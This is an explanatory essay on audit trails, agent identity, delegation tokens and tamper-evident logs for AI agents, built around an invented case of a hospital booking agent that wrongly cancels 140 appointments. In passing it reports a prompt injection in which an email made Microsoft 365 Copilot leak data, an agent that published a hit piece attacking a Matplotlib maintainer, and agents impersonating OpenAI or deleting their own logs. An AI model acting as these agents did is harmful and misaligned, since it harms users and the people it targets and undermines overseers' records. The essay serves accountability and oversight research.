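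Suppose the scaffolding had shortened the notice to "Week beginning 15 June: eye clinic closed." The model would have acted sensibly on a bad summary, and the vendor would need to repair the summariser. If the model received the full notice and still searched to Friday, the vendor needs a check on the dates or a better model, and the hospital might reword its notices. The notice in the files and the tool calls are identical in both cases, so an investigator can distinguish the cases only by reading the text sent to the model. Saving the template that the scaffolding fills in would not preserve that text, because the summary did not exist until the task was running.

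In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) draw on accident investigation in fields such as aviation and reach the same requirement. They say investigators need a model's complete inputs to reconstruct an incident, and also ask for the inputs and outputs of each scaffolding component. In the hospital's case, those records would show the notice that went into the summariser and the shortened version that came out.

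In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe the attack but omit the intermediate prompts and outputs. In their case study of the attack, Ezell and colleagues could not determine from this public evidence whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the commands hidden in the email from its user's requests, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They also could not judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

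### Causes outside the run

A trace covers one task, but the cause of an error may lie in a decision made months earlier. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups: system factors such as training and standing instructions, contextual factors such as the task and the information supplied, and "cognitive errors", their term for observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act. They match each kind of record to the causes it can reveal. The user's prompt, for example, can reveal only contextual factors, and change logs only system factors, while the model's outputs and written reasoning can help reveal all three kinds of cause.

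They also separate what a developer or deployer should put in an incident report from what it should only keep. The report would contain the system's exact version, its non-sensitive settings, a description of its tools, and a redacted log. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs and share them only if an investigator asks. It would also keep a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, which activity logs may not show. For instance, a log of what an agent saw in a web browser may not show that somebody had accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

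Their table of useful information has no separate row for approvals. Ojewale and colleagues make approvals central, recording each approval, waiver and sign-off as an event in the trail, with its reason and scope. They also number the versions of prompts, tool definitions and safety policies, so that every change has an author and a time. In another of their hypothetical cases, a bank's assistant recommends a mortgage that the bank later finds unsuitable for the customer. The bank has to establish which version was serving that customer, whether anyone had applied an emergency fix, and who had authorised it, which a record of the conversation alone would not show.

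For the booking agent, this would mean linking the approval entry to the document it was based on. Perhaps the manager allowed unsigned cancellations on condition that the agent never cancelled more than 40 at once, and the vendor removed the limit in April to clear a backlog. The trace would show that the agent made 140 cancellations with a valid permission, and the governance record would show that the permission had depended on the limit the vendor removed.

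An approval entry can also make human checking look more thorough than it was. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where an assistant drafts visit notes, and they want to know how often clinicians accepted the assistant's suggestions with minimal edits. A booking system could similarly record how long the approver had the list open, because forty approvals in a minute would be evidence that nobody read them.

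The two proposals suit different investigations, and a hospital needs both. Ezell and colleagues start from a single incident and work backward, so their list is the better guide to what a trace should contain. Ojewale and colleagues follow the system from the choice of model to monitoring in use, so their proposal is more useful when many small changes have accumulated.

### Whether reasons can be recovered later

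Unlike those two proposals, *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) has the agent state its reasons in a fixed form. At every step, the agent fills in three fields of an Agent Execution Record: intent (why it chose the action), observation (what it concluded from the result) and inference (how that changes its plan). The record also holds successive versions of the plan and the explanations the agent rejected.

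Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can in general rebuild these fields later from saved states. Many agent frameworks save the state after each step: the messages so far, the framework's own variables, and the tool calls with their results. They imagine two runs of an agent that investigates database faults. Both runs check the same component and get the same result, but one does so because its plan covers every layer in turn, and the other because an error code pointed there. If the saved states are identical, any method of inferring the reason from the state must give the same answer for both runs, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

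The logic is sound, but it proves less than it seems to. The paper defines the saved material to include the full text of every model response, so if the agent wrote down its reason, the two states differ and an investigator can read the difference. If it did not, an intent field would have made it write something, but not necessarily its real reason. Vispute and Kadam accept that the fields are self-reports and may be rationalisations, a problem that affects all written reasoning. Once an agent fills in the intent field as part of its response, an ordinary saved state contains that field too. The benefit therefore comes from asking for reasons when the agent acts and in a fixed form, and any logging system could store the answers.

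Asking at the time matters because if the manager asks the agent the next morning why it searched to Friday, she gets a new output produced from a different text, not a record of the night before. A fixed form matters when there are many tasks to compare. With 2,000 tasks a day, the vendor could search the observation field for every notice that the agent took to mean a closure of several days. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that someone could extract the same information from free text, with some error. They give no figure for that error, and they have not yet run their planned tests of how faithful the agent's own entries are.

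For the Thursday appointment, the notice and the search dates show the misreading even without a stated reason. A stated reason could indicate whether the agent took "week beginning" to mean the whole week or was following an instruction to allow extra days for building work. An investigator should treat that reason as a lead to check against the instructions.

The most useful part of the paper may be its precaution against relying on the agent's own account. Separate software sits between the agent and its tools and copies every call to a file that the agent can read but cannot alter. After each session, a script compares those copies with the agent's own record and scores their agreement from 0 to 1. This would catch an agent that reports searching in the Montreal region when its call named Ashburn. The booking vendor could do the same by recording tool calls where they enter the booking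 system and taking the database change from the database itself.

### What the law and the draft standards specify

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must support the provider's monitoring after sale, let deployers monitor the system's operation, and make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications. This requirement, like the other obligations on these systems, will not apply before December 2027.

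Article 12 lists specific fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Such a system must record:

- when each use started and ended
- the reference database it searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Every other high-risk system has to record "events relevant for" the article's purposes, and the provider must work out which events qualify. The article does not mention prompts, tool calls or approvals. A provider could argue that a list of times and error codes is enough, and a regulator could disagree. The booking agent is probably not high-risk, so its vendor has even more freedom to choose what to record.

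Standards are supposed to narrow the choice of what to record, but the relevant ones are unfinished. According to Smith (2026), *Two standards, one architecture*, an international standard supplies the technical content and a European one connects it to the EU AI Act. A company that follows a European standard approved for this purpose is presumed to comply with the law. In June 2026 the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970 (*Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*), had just reached its final draft, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. ISO/IEC 24970 was still a final draft in September.

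An earlier version, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), uses risk to decide which events to log. An entry can include the time, source, event type, data and severity. The provider must explain and justify its criteria for choosing events, the accuracy of its timestamps, and any limits it sets for storage or privacy reasons. It must also specify what the system does when the log runs out of space. For an agent that cancels appointments, the safest response is to stop, because it would otherwise keep acting without leaving evidence.

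Choosing events by risk works badly for errors nobody foresaw, and the draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. Its list of triggers includes software errors, outlier inputs and possible attacks, none of which occurred on the night of the 140 cancellations. The list also includes users' requests and their outcomes. A vendor would have evidence of the error if it logged these routinely, but not if it logged only anomalies.

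The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system operated in conformity with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The booking agent would meet both conditions, because it was the approved version and cancelling appointments when a clinic closes is its job. Logs could therefore satisfy this definition without explaining the error. The draft is stricter in another respect, since it counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event, such as a confirmation that was never sent to a patient.

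OpenTelemetry, the monitoring toolkit, defines common names for the parts of a trace, so that the hospital's tools can read the vendor's records. Its conventions for model calls and for agents, set out in *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, both have the status "Development", so they may still change. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, advises companies to adopt them but keep track of which version they use.

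The conventions cover the type of operation, its duration and the number of tokens, but according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, the event that holds the chat history and parameters is opt-in. A vendor that keeps the toolkit's default settings could therefore have a trace of all 12 model calls but no copy of the notice as the agent read it.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more detailed format. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Anyone may submit such a draft. The IETF has not adopted this one, and it expires in February 2027 unless Sharif renews it. The draft also misdescribes the law. It dates the logging duty to August 2026 and claims that Article 12(2) requires systems to follow recognised standards, though the article contains no such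 requirement.

The draft has 12 mandatory fields, among them the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome, and a link to the previous record, which helps expose tampering. One field shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems, a record of the authorisation must come before any action that changes outside data. That is a good rule for the booking agent too. If it crashed halfway through the cancellations, the hospital would still know what the agent had been about to do.

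The format's weakness is what it leaves out. The model's name is optional, and to protect privacy, Sharif's March version stores a tool call's arguments only as a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and the text cannot be read directly from it. If the estates office has since reworded the notice, an investigator can use the recorded hash to prove that the agent read a different wording, but not to recover that wording. An investigator could recover short, predictable values, such as a pair of dates, by hashing every plausible pair until one matched. An intruder could do the same, so a plain hash is weak protection for a date or an appointment number.

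### What full recording costs

Suppose each model call, with its input and output, takes up 120 kilobytes, or roughly 20,000 words. The booking agent then produces

2,000 tasks × 12 calls × 120 KB = 2.88 GB a day

which is about 1.05 terabytes a year. That fits on one ordinary disk, so the price of storage is a poor excuse for a single hospital. A vendor with 200 such customers would have 210 terabytes a year to store, index and protect. Logging can also slow a system down, as the draft ISO/IEC standard warns.

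Most of this text is repetition, because the scaffolding sends the history again with every call. If the standing instructions and tool descriptions take 55 KB and each call adds 10 KB of new material, the first call is 65 KB, the twelfth is 175 KB, and the average is 120 KB. Storing all twelve calls in full takes 1,440 KB. If the vendor instead stores each piece once and keeps an ordered list of the pieces in each call, the task adds only 120 KB. The vendor needs to store the instructions and tool descriptions again only when they change.

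| What the vendor keeps | Per day | Per year | What it can no longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call in full | 2.88 GB | 1.05 TB | Nothing that the text could answer |
| Each piece of text once | 0.24 GB | 88 GB | Nothing, while all the pieces survive |
| A random 5% of tasks in full | 0.14 GB | 53 GB | Any question about the other 95% |
| A 2 KB summary of each task | 0.004 GB | 1.5 GB | What the agent was shown and the exact calls it made |

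Storing each piece once is the best of these choices, but losing one shared piece damages every record that refers to it. If the scaffolding replaces part of the history with a summary, the vendor must also save that summary as a new piece, or the rebuilt text will differ from what the model received.

Sampling is adequate for estimating how often the agent misreads notices, but nearly useless for investigating a complaint. All 140 cancellations came from one task, and the vendor had a 5% chance of keeping its trace. The vendor could also keep the trace of every task with more than ten cancellations. That rule would have kept this trace, but it would miss a task that wrongly cancelled a single cancer scan.

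Summaries shorten the record the most, but they also lose the most information. If the agent writes "Eye clinic closed 15 to 19 June; 140 appointments cancelled", the summary records the misreading as fact.

Vispute and Kadam also present their format as a way to save space. For a stylised investigation of ten steps, they estimate 560 KB for saved states and 25 to 130 KB for their own records. Much of that difference probably comes from saved states repeating earlier data. If each step added the same amount of data and each state repeated everything before it, the ten states would hold 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 times that amount, which would make each addition about 10 KB. Storing each addition once would take about 102 KB, within the range they estimate for their own format.

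### Keeping the text without exposing patients

Privacy is the weightier objection to full recording. The notice contains no names, but the booking system's list of appointments shows who is attending which clinic, and therefore something about their health. A year of complete traces would be a second copy of the hospital's booking records, held by a vendor and attractive to thieves. EU data protection law also requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need.

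Redaction removes or replaces personal details. If software replaces each name with a consistent code, an investigator can still follow one patient through the trace. But if an agent has confused two patients with similar names, the investigator needs the original names as evidence. Software that treats dates as personal data might also delete the search's end date, which is the error in this case. Ezell and colleagues avoid most of this loss by redacting only the copy that goes into an incident report, while the company keeps the complete trace.

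Encryption preserves all the evidence as long as somebody has the key. If the key is lost, the encrypted records can't be read, and if only the vendor holds it, the hospital needs the vendor's help to read records of its own errors. Encrypted text is also harder to search, because staff looking for other notices that the agent misread would have to decrypt thousands of unrelated traces.

Restricted access causes delay and removes the chance that somebody notices the error by accident. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow the vendor to store the text apart from the trace, which suits the hospital. The manager could see the tool calls and the database changes, which is enough to find the 140 patients and ring them. A named investigator would open the text later, and the system would record his access. But the manager could not compare the notice as sent with the search dates at nine in the morning,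 when she might have spotted the mistake herself.

Some companies go further and arrange for the model developer to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic offer such agreements to approved customers, and that these may make a full investigation impossible. The vendor would then have the only copy of the text, so the hospital's contract should require the vendor to keep it.

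## Tying each action to a system, a person and a permission

Even with a complete trace, the hospital may be unable to show who was responsible for the 140 cancellations. The database entry for appointment 80213 includes the account that made the change. If that account is "bookings-service", and the agent, the reminder software and two night clerks all use it, the hospital can't tell from the entry which of the four made the change.

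People outside the organisation have less information about who or what took an action. Suppose the agent also emails a charity that drives patients to the eye clinic to cancel Thursday's minibus. The charity's organiser cannot open the hospital's logs. She has a message from a no-reply address, and she needs to find someone who can tell her whether to send the bus.

The hospital and the charity need different identifiers. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which pick out a system within one organisation's domain, from global ones, which work from anywhere on the internet. The hospital's investigator can identify the system from the name "booking-agent-3", but the charity can't. If the email carried a global identifier that the hospital could match to its local one, the organiser could quote it over the phone and a clerk could find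 the task.

### One instruction, two agents

Suppose the vendor has split the work, so that the booking agent reads notices and decides what to do, and a separate records agent makes the changes. A sound chain of delegation would look like this:

1. In March the bookings manager signs a standing permission that lets the booking agent cancel appointments when a clinic closes.
2. At 02:14 the booking agent receives the notice. The hospital's login system issues it a token, a short-lived digital pass, with the manager as the person it acts for and the booking agent as the actor.
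3. The booking agent asks the records agent to cancel 140 appointments. The login system exchanges the first token for a second, which has the records agent as the current actor and the booking agent as the previous one.
4. The records agent presents the second token to the booking database. The database checks it, cancels appointment 80213 and copies the whole chain into its log.

Anyone who later reads that log entry can trace the cancelled appointment back to the manager. The format already exists as an extension of OAuth 2.0, a common framework for letting one program act for a user in another. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain of delegation doesn't limit the authority passed along it. Authority should narrow at each step, yet the records agent could receive permission to create and move appointments when its job only requires cancelling them.

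Ordinary tokens also don't track earlier actions. If the manager's permission had a limit of 40 cancellations, the token would still be valid for the 140th. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a central record of what each person or agent may do. Before each action, software reserves capacity under both the per-transaction limit and the cumulative limit, then issues a single-use credential. It would not issue one for the 41st cancellation.

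*Overlaying Governance* (2026) requires a delegation chain to begin with a user who is permitted to access the resource herself, so the manager could not delegate the cancellation of cancer scans if she had no power to cancel them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes a formal result that one unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent after it. If the booking agent cannot prove its identity, the records agent's actions cannot be reliably traced to the manager, even if the records agent itself is identified.

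### Shared keys and borrowed logins

Few organisations have taken even the first step. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, fixed passwords that one program uses to access another. Other organisations let agents use a human's login.

A shared key hides which task an action belonged to. SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key* gives the example of an agent that processes expense claims. The log shows that the agent's account called the expenses system, but not whose claim prompted the call. A borrowed login does more damage because it creates a false record. If the booking agent used the manager's password, the database would show that she cancelled 140 appointments at 02:16, and she would have to prove that she hadn't.

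The same thing happens between companies. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, from buying on its site and complained, among other things, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Amazon's terms require agents to send a short identifying text with their requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals* compares this to asking people to state their name at an unmonitored door. The comparison is fair because any program can send any text. Still, the text would let Amazon's records distinguish agents that send it truthfully from their users.

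An agent with its own identity still needs a permission that others can read. In Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank lists what every grant of authority should record. The hospital could fill in her list as follows:

| Item | The booking agent's permission |
|---|---|
| Principal | The hospital |
| Grantor | The bookings manager |
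| Actor | The booking agent |
| Permitted acts and limits | Cancel outpatient appointments when a clinic closes, up to 40 per notice |
| Individual or joint | Alone up to 40, jointly with a clerk above that |
| Validity and status | March to August, active |
| Further delegation | To the records agent, for cancellations only |

Narrow, short-lived permissions also improve the evidence. If a token works for one task and expires after an hour, every action under that token belongs to that task, and an investigator can start from any one of the 140 cancellations and find the rest. With a key that has been valid for three years, she has to guess from the timestamps which actions belong to which task.

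Some designs keep credentials away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a custodian that holds the credentials, checks the agent's permission and carries out the matching operation, so the agent has no credentials to leak or share. A product from the password company 1Password similarly enters the user's password into a web page without showing it to Anthropic's Claude, and access ends with the task, according to Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay*. This protects the password, but the site's log will probably still show an ordinary login by the user unless the site can identify the agent some other way.

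Identities also go out of date. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* lists accounts that remain after their agents are gone, and "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities change while its level of trust stays the same. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that the agent's human owner issue a credential that expires on a set date, and that the owner can revoke sooner. The hospital could also cancel the booking agent's permission whenever the vendor changes the model, and require the manager to renew it.

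Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things people mean by an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent, the running program, and the authority delegated to it. The vendor's other customers may use the same model as the hospital, but only one running program misread the notice that night. An investigator needs to identify all four but should not expect any of them to explain the error, because the right agent, acting for the right manager under a valid permission, can still cancel the wrong appointments.

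### Identifiers for people outside

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes agent identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. Whoever designs an identifier has to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved. An attached "agent card" could describe the underlying system, the tools the agent can use, and the people and companies behind it.

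*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, roughly one chat session or one agent run. Two instances of the same system can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one. The ID would combine a unique string with information such as previous incidents, and would link to the IDs of any agents that the instance started or that started it.

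The paper gives the example of a user whose agent starts several others, through different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each calling agent's ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, investigators follow the links between the IDs back to the first agent and its user. The paper concedes that investigators might also find them by tracing internet addresses, but with more time and effort.

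An ID is useful only if the recipient can trust it. Somebody might alter it in transit, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. The agents that filled the German wiki with messages identified themselves as OpenAI's, which any program could have done. A digital signature exposes a forgery, but the issuer also has to bind the ID to the particular output to prevent a genuine ID from being reused.

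Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add identity binding, which means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. An intermediary could keep the name private, as internet providers do with their customers' names, and release it when an investigation requires it.

### What organisations have adopted

Nearly three years after the first of these proposals, no single standard ties each action to a system, a person and a permission. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines in April 2026 and rated only one entry, the WIMSE/SPIFFE pair, as ready for use. It gives running programs short-lived certificates that identify what is connecting but not what it may do. The researchers also found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations.

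Governments are still gathering views. In February 2026 NIST published Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a possible project. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST summarizes them on its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and still invites comments there. China has gone further on paper. Its national standard for connecting agents includes a common identity management system, Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports.

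In her November assessment of public services, Eichholtzer rated existing systems strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. The means of confirming that a specific action falls within an agent's authority remain "to be built".

Payments are the exception, at least for single purchases. Suppose a patient asks her shopping agent to buy reading glasses for €30. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as *Provable Authority* describes it, her authorisation is a signed mandate that includes a hash of the transaction's contents. If the agent or the shop changes the glasses or the price, the hash no longer matches. The protocol also checks cryptographic keys to tie the mandate to the party entitled to use it, and returns a receipt. OpenAI and Stripe's protocol standardises checkout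 by agents, and Visa's authenticates agents to merchants.

A mandate's signature remains valid after its first use, so someone could present the mandate again, and a system might accept two copies that arrive at the same time. Researchers have proposed an addition to Google's protocol that ties each mandate to its context and allows it to be used only once.

The booking agent's permission is much looser than a payment mandate, because it covers a type of action and the manager signed it months before. If the hospital had required a mandate for the exact list, the manager would have seen 140 names for a one-day closure and might well have stopped the cancellations. But the hospital would also have had to hold its night-time cancellations until she arrived, so it would make sense to require mandates only for long lists or urgent appointments.

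### The graph of one cancellation

A token records who delegated to whom, but it does not connect the cancellation to the notice. A provenance graph can record both the delegation and that connection. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard defines three classes for such graphs. An entity is a thing, such as a notice or a database record. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that is responsible for an activity.

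Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend the standard to AI agents. They add activities for each tool run and each call to a model, and entities for the prompt, the response and the model with its settings. Links between them mostly run backwards, from a result to its source. For appointment 80213, the graph would contain these:

- *wasGeneratedBy* leads from the entity "80213, cancelled" to an activity, the cancellation command at 02:16. The command *used* the entity "80213, booked".
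- *wasInformedBy* leads from the command to the records agent's model call, which *used* the booking agent's instruction to cancel 140 appointments.
- *wasGeneratedBy* leads from that instruction to a model call by the booking agent, which *used* the list of 140 appointments.
- *wasGeneratedBy* leads from the list to the search for 15 to 19 June, and *wasInformedBy* from the search to an earlier model call, which *used* the notice.
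- *wasAttributedTo* leads from the notice to the estates office.
- *wasAssociatedWith* leads from the command to the records agent. *actedOnBehalfOf* leads from the records agent to the booking agent, and from there to the manager.

A clerk with one patient's complaint could follow the links back to the search, then forward to the other 139 patients. Souza and colleagues designed their model for this kind of tracing and demonstrated it on a metal 3D printing process at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An AI agent chooses the settings for each layer, and each decision influences the next, so one mistake can spread through thousands of layers. In this preliminary demonstration, the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished, and the software recorded only an identifier and a name for the agent. The model attaches people and organisations to a whole campaign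 of work, so the hospital would have to add links from each agent to the manager.

PROV has a more basic limit. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that PROV's vocabulary can describe most of what agents do, sometimes with stricter definitions, but cannot directly express whether one piece of content supports or contradicts another. The booking graph shows that the search depended on the notice, but not that their dates disagree, so a person or a program still has to compare the dates.

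### Marks on code and media

An outsider who finds a changed file usually has no graph to consult and must rely on whatever marks are attached to the file. Programmers commonly track code changes with Git, which stores an author's name and a message with each commit, or saved set of changes. Some programming agents add a line to the message, such as "Co-authored-by" and the tool's name. The Linux kernel project asks for an "Assisted-by" line and lets only humans add the sign-off that certifies their right to submit the code. After an error, the sign-off is more useful because it identifies a person to contact. But anyone can delete these lines or type false ones.

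The C2PA standard binds a signed manifest to an image, sound or video file. The manifest contains statements about the file's origin, such as which tool produced it and what edits followed, and software can show it to viewers as "Content Credentials". EU law now requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way, but the mark need not identify anyone. Chan and Kolt explain in their paper on IDs that a C2PA statement can refer to an ID but is not itself an ID, and that a watermark usually indicates only that AI produced the content.

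A valid manifest is good evidence that the holder of a particular key made the statements it contains about a file, and that nobody has changed the file since. It is not evidence that the statements are true, and it may leave out who asked for the file or why.

The absence of a mark is much weaker evidence, because the tool may never have added one, and people can strip metadata and may be able to remove watermarks. Suppose that half of 100 images come from AI, and that 20 of those 50 still have their marks when a reader sees them. Of the 80 unmarked images, 30 come from AI. Finding no mark therefore lowers the probability that an image came from AI from 50% to 37.5%, which is far from showing that a person made it.

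### An agent with no known operator

In February 2026 an agent wrote a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun had submitted a small performance improvement, which Willison thought was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh closed it, and the agent responded with a link to the post.

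Shambaugh could see the account, the code and the post, but he did not know who was running the agent. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* reports 59 hours of continuous activity on GitHub, which is strong evidence that a machine was operating the account but does not show whose machine it was.

The operator came forward later that month, still anonymous. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh writes that the operator called the agent a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that people can run on their own machines. It had its own accounts and an isolated virtual machine. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after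 the attack. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026) reports that the operator then deleted the virtual machine and the server. The operator claims to have been hands-off, and the deleted files were probably the best evidence for or against that.

The agent had its own accounts, as security specialists recommend. This kept its actions separate from the operator's, but nothing linked the accounts to a person. A separate identity therefore lets the deployer, who knows who owns it, trace an agent's actions to a person, but can make this harder for outsiders.

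Instance IDs might not have helped either. Chan, Kolt and their co-authors rely mainly on the companies that run AI systems to issue them, and leave to future work the agents that users run themselves. A model company could have attached an ID to every response, but the operator's software could have discarded it before posting. GitHub was better placed to help, because it could have refused contributions from agents without a verified owner.

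### How much identification to require

Requiring every agent to carry its user's name would have given Shambaugh someone to contact, but it would also let a hospital identify a nurse who had used an agent to send evidence of bad care to a regulator. Chan, Wei and their co-authors warn that less anonymity can endanger people's safety, hinder whistleblowing and discourage people from expressing new ideas. *Visibility into AI Agents* adds that as agents take over people's errands, records about agents become records about people. The companies that run the agents see all of these records, which makes them an obvious source for a government seeking information about people.

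Even an ID without a name can expose its user. If a patient's agent presents the same ID to a pharmacy, a bank and a dating site, the three businesses can combine their records, much as advertisers do with cookies. If somebody else's agent sends spam under a stolen ID, the innocent user may lack the money or expertise to show what happened. Chan, Kolt and their co-authors therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

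Much of this conflict disappears if outsiders can reach an operator without learning who the operator is. Shambaugh first needed somebody to stop the agent, and an intermediary could have forwarded that request without revealing the operator's name. He would need the name only to seek a legal remedy, and a court could then decide whether he should have it. This arrangement depends on whether the intermediary has checked the operator's identity and can keep it from hackers and from officials who have no good reason to ask for it.

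*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests grading access to records in a similar way. A regulator that wants to know how often agents cancel appointments needs only totals. An investigator who asks for records identifying a particular user should have to show a compelling need or get an independent adjudicator's approval.

The case for requiring IDs is strongest where agents move large sums or contact people, the settings that Chan, Kolt and their co-authors single out. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with tighter limits. That seems right for private individuals. A hospital has no comparable claim to anonymity, so its agent's email to the charity should include the hospital's name, a task number and a telephone number that somebody answers, though the manager's name can stay in the hospital's log.

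## Keeping records that cannot be quietly changed

The traces and permissions that connect the 140 cancellations to the bookings manager are stored in ordinary files and databases, which anyone with the right access can edit. Suppose, in the invented example, that the vendor's engineer who removed the limit of 40 cancellations in April hears about the error in June and changes the record to show that the manager removed the limit. If nothing exposes the change, the hospital will blame the wrong person.

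No design can stop every quiet change to a record, so most are meant to make records tamper-evident, meaning that someone who checks them can detect a later change. The right protection depends on who or what might damage the records.

An AI agent may be able to write to its own log, and it could erase evidence without meaning to deceive anyone. For example, an agent that runs short of disk space might delete old files, including its own log. The hospital should not let the agent's account change or delete log files. Ojewale and colleagues propose a store that lets many tools add entries but doesn't allow changes to existing entries.

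An intruder often wants to delete the evidence of how he got in. If the logging software immediately sends each entry to a second machine with different passwords, he has to break into both machines to delete it.

The operator's own staff are harder to guard against, because their access is legitimate. A database administrator can edit a table and may also hold the keys that sign the log. It helps to give the booking system and its logs different administrators, but a company can still alter its records if both administrators agree to it. The only protection against that is evidence held by someone outside the company.

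Faults also destroy records, as when a disk fails or a crash cuts an entry in half. Cryptography can only detect this damage, so backups are needed to restore the missing text.

### Hash chains

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and no one knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under a modern hash function such as SHA-256. In a hash chain, every entry after the first contains the hash of the previous entry.

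The table shows three entries from the hospital's records. Real SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters, while these are invented and have four.

| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: manager permits up to 40 cancellations per notice | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14 April: vendor removes the limit | 7c1e | a903 |
| 3 | 10 June: agent cancels 140 appointments | a903 | 52fb |

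1. The software writes entry 1 and computes its hash, 7c1e.
2. It writes entry 2 with 7c1e inside it and hashes the whole entry, which gives a903.
3. It writes entry 3 with a903 inside it and gets 52fb. The hospital emails 52fb to its auditor.
4. The engineer changes "vendor" to "manager" in entry 2.
5. The auditor recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets e6d0. Entry 3 still contains a903, so the check fails.

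The engineer could also replace a903 with e6d0 in entry 3. The entries would then agree with each other, but the hash of entry 3 would change from 52fb to, say, 18b4, which wouldn't match the 52fb in the auditor's email. Without that email, the forged chain would pass every test. A chain therefore lets the hospital protect a whole log by protecting one short value.

A check can also fail when nobody has tampered with the record. If two programs store the same record with its fields in different orders, they get different hashes. Sharif's draft format for agent logs avoids this by prescribing one way to write out a record before hashing it.

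A plain hash chain contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can alter an entry and recompute the hashes. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* adds a key that changes after every entry. The logging machine starts with a secret key that a trusted machine also holds. It uses the key to compute a seal for the first entry, hashes the key to make the next one, and erases the old key. An intruder who later takes over the logging machine finds only the current key and cannot work backwards to the keys that sealed earlier entries. The trusted machine has the first key, so it can recompute all the others and check every seal.

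Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that their method cannot protect entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, and that it can reveal a deletion but not prevent one. They also say that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one should simply send each entry there as it occurs. A hospital's booking agent has such a connection, so their method is better suited to devices that are often offline, such as the electronic wallets they had in mind.

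### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

To check an old entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to follow the chain from that entry to the latest hash he trusts. The booking agent makes 24,000 model calls a day, so its chain reaches a million entries in about six weeks. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter.

For a log of eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four new hashes, pairs those to get two, and pairs those to get one. The last hash is the root, and it depends on every entry. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the vendor supplies the entry and three hashes:

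- the hash of entry 4
- the joint hash of entries 1 and 2
- the joint hash of entries 5 to 8

The auditor hashes entry 3 himself and combines the result with each of these in turn. If he arrives at the root that the vendor published earlier, entry 3 was in the log in exactly that form. This is an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to it. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs

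20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

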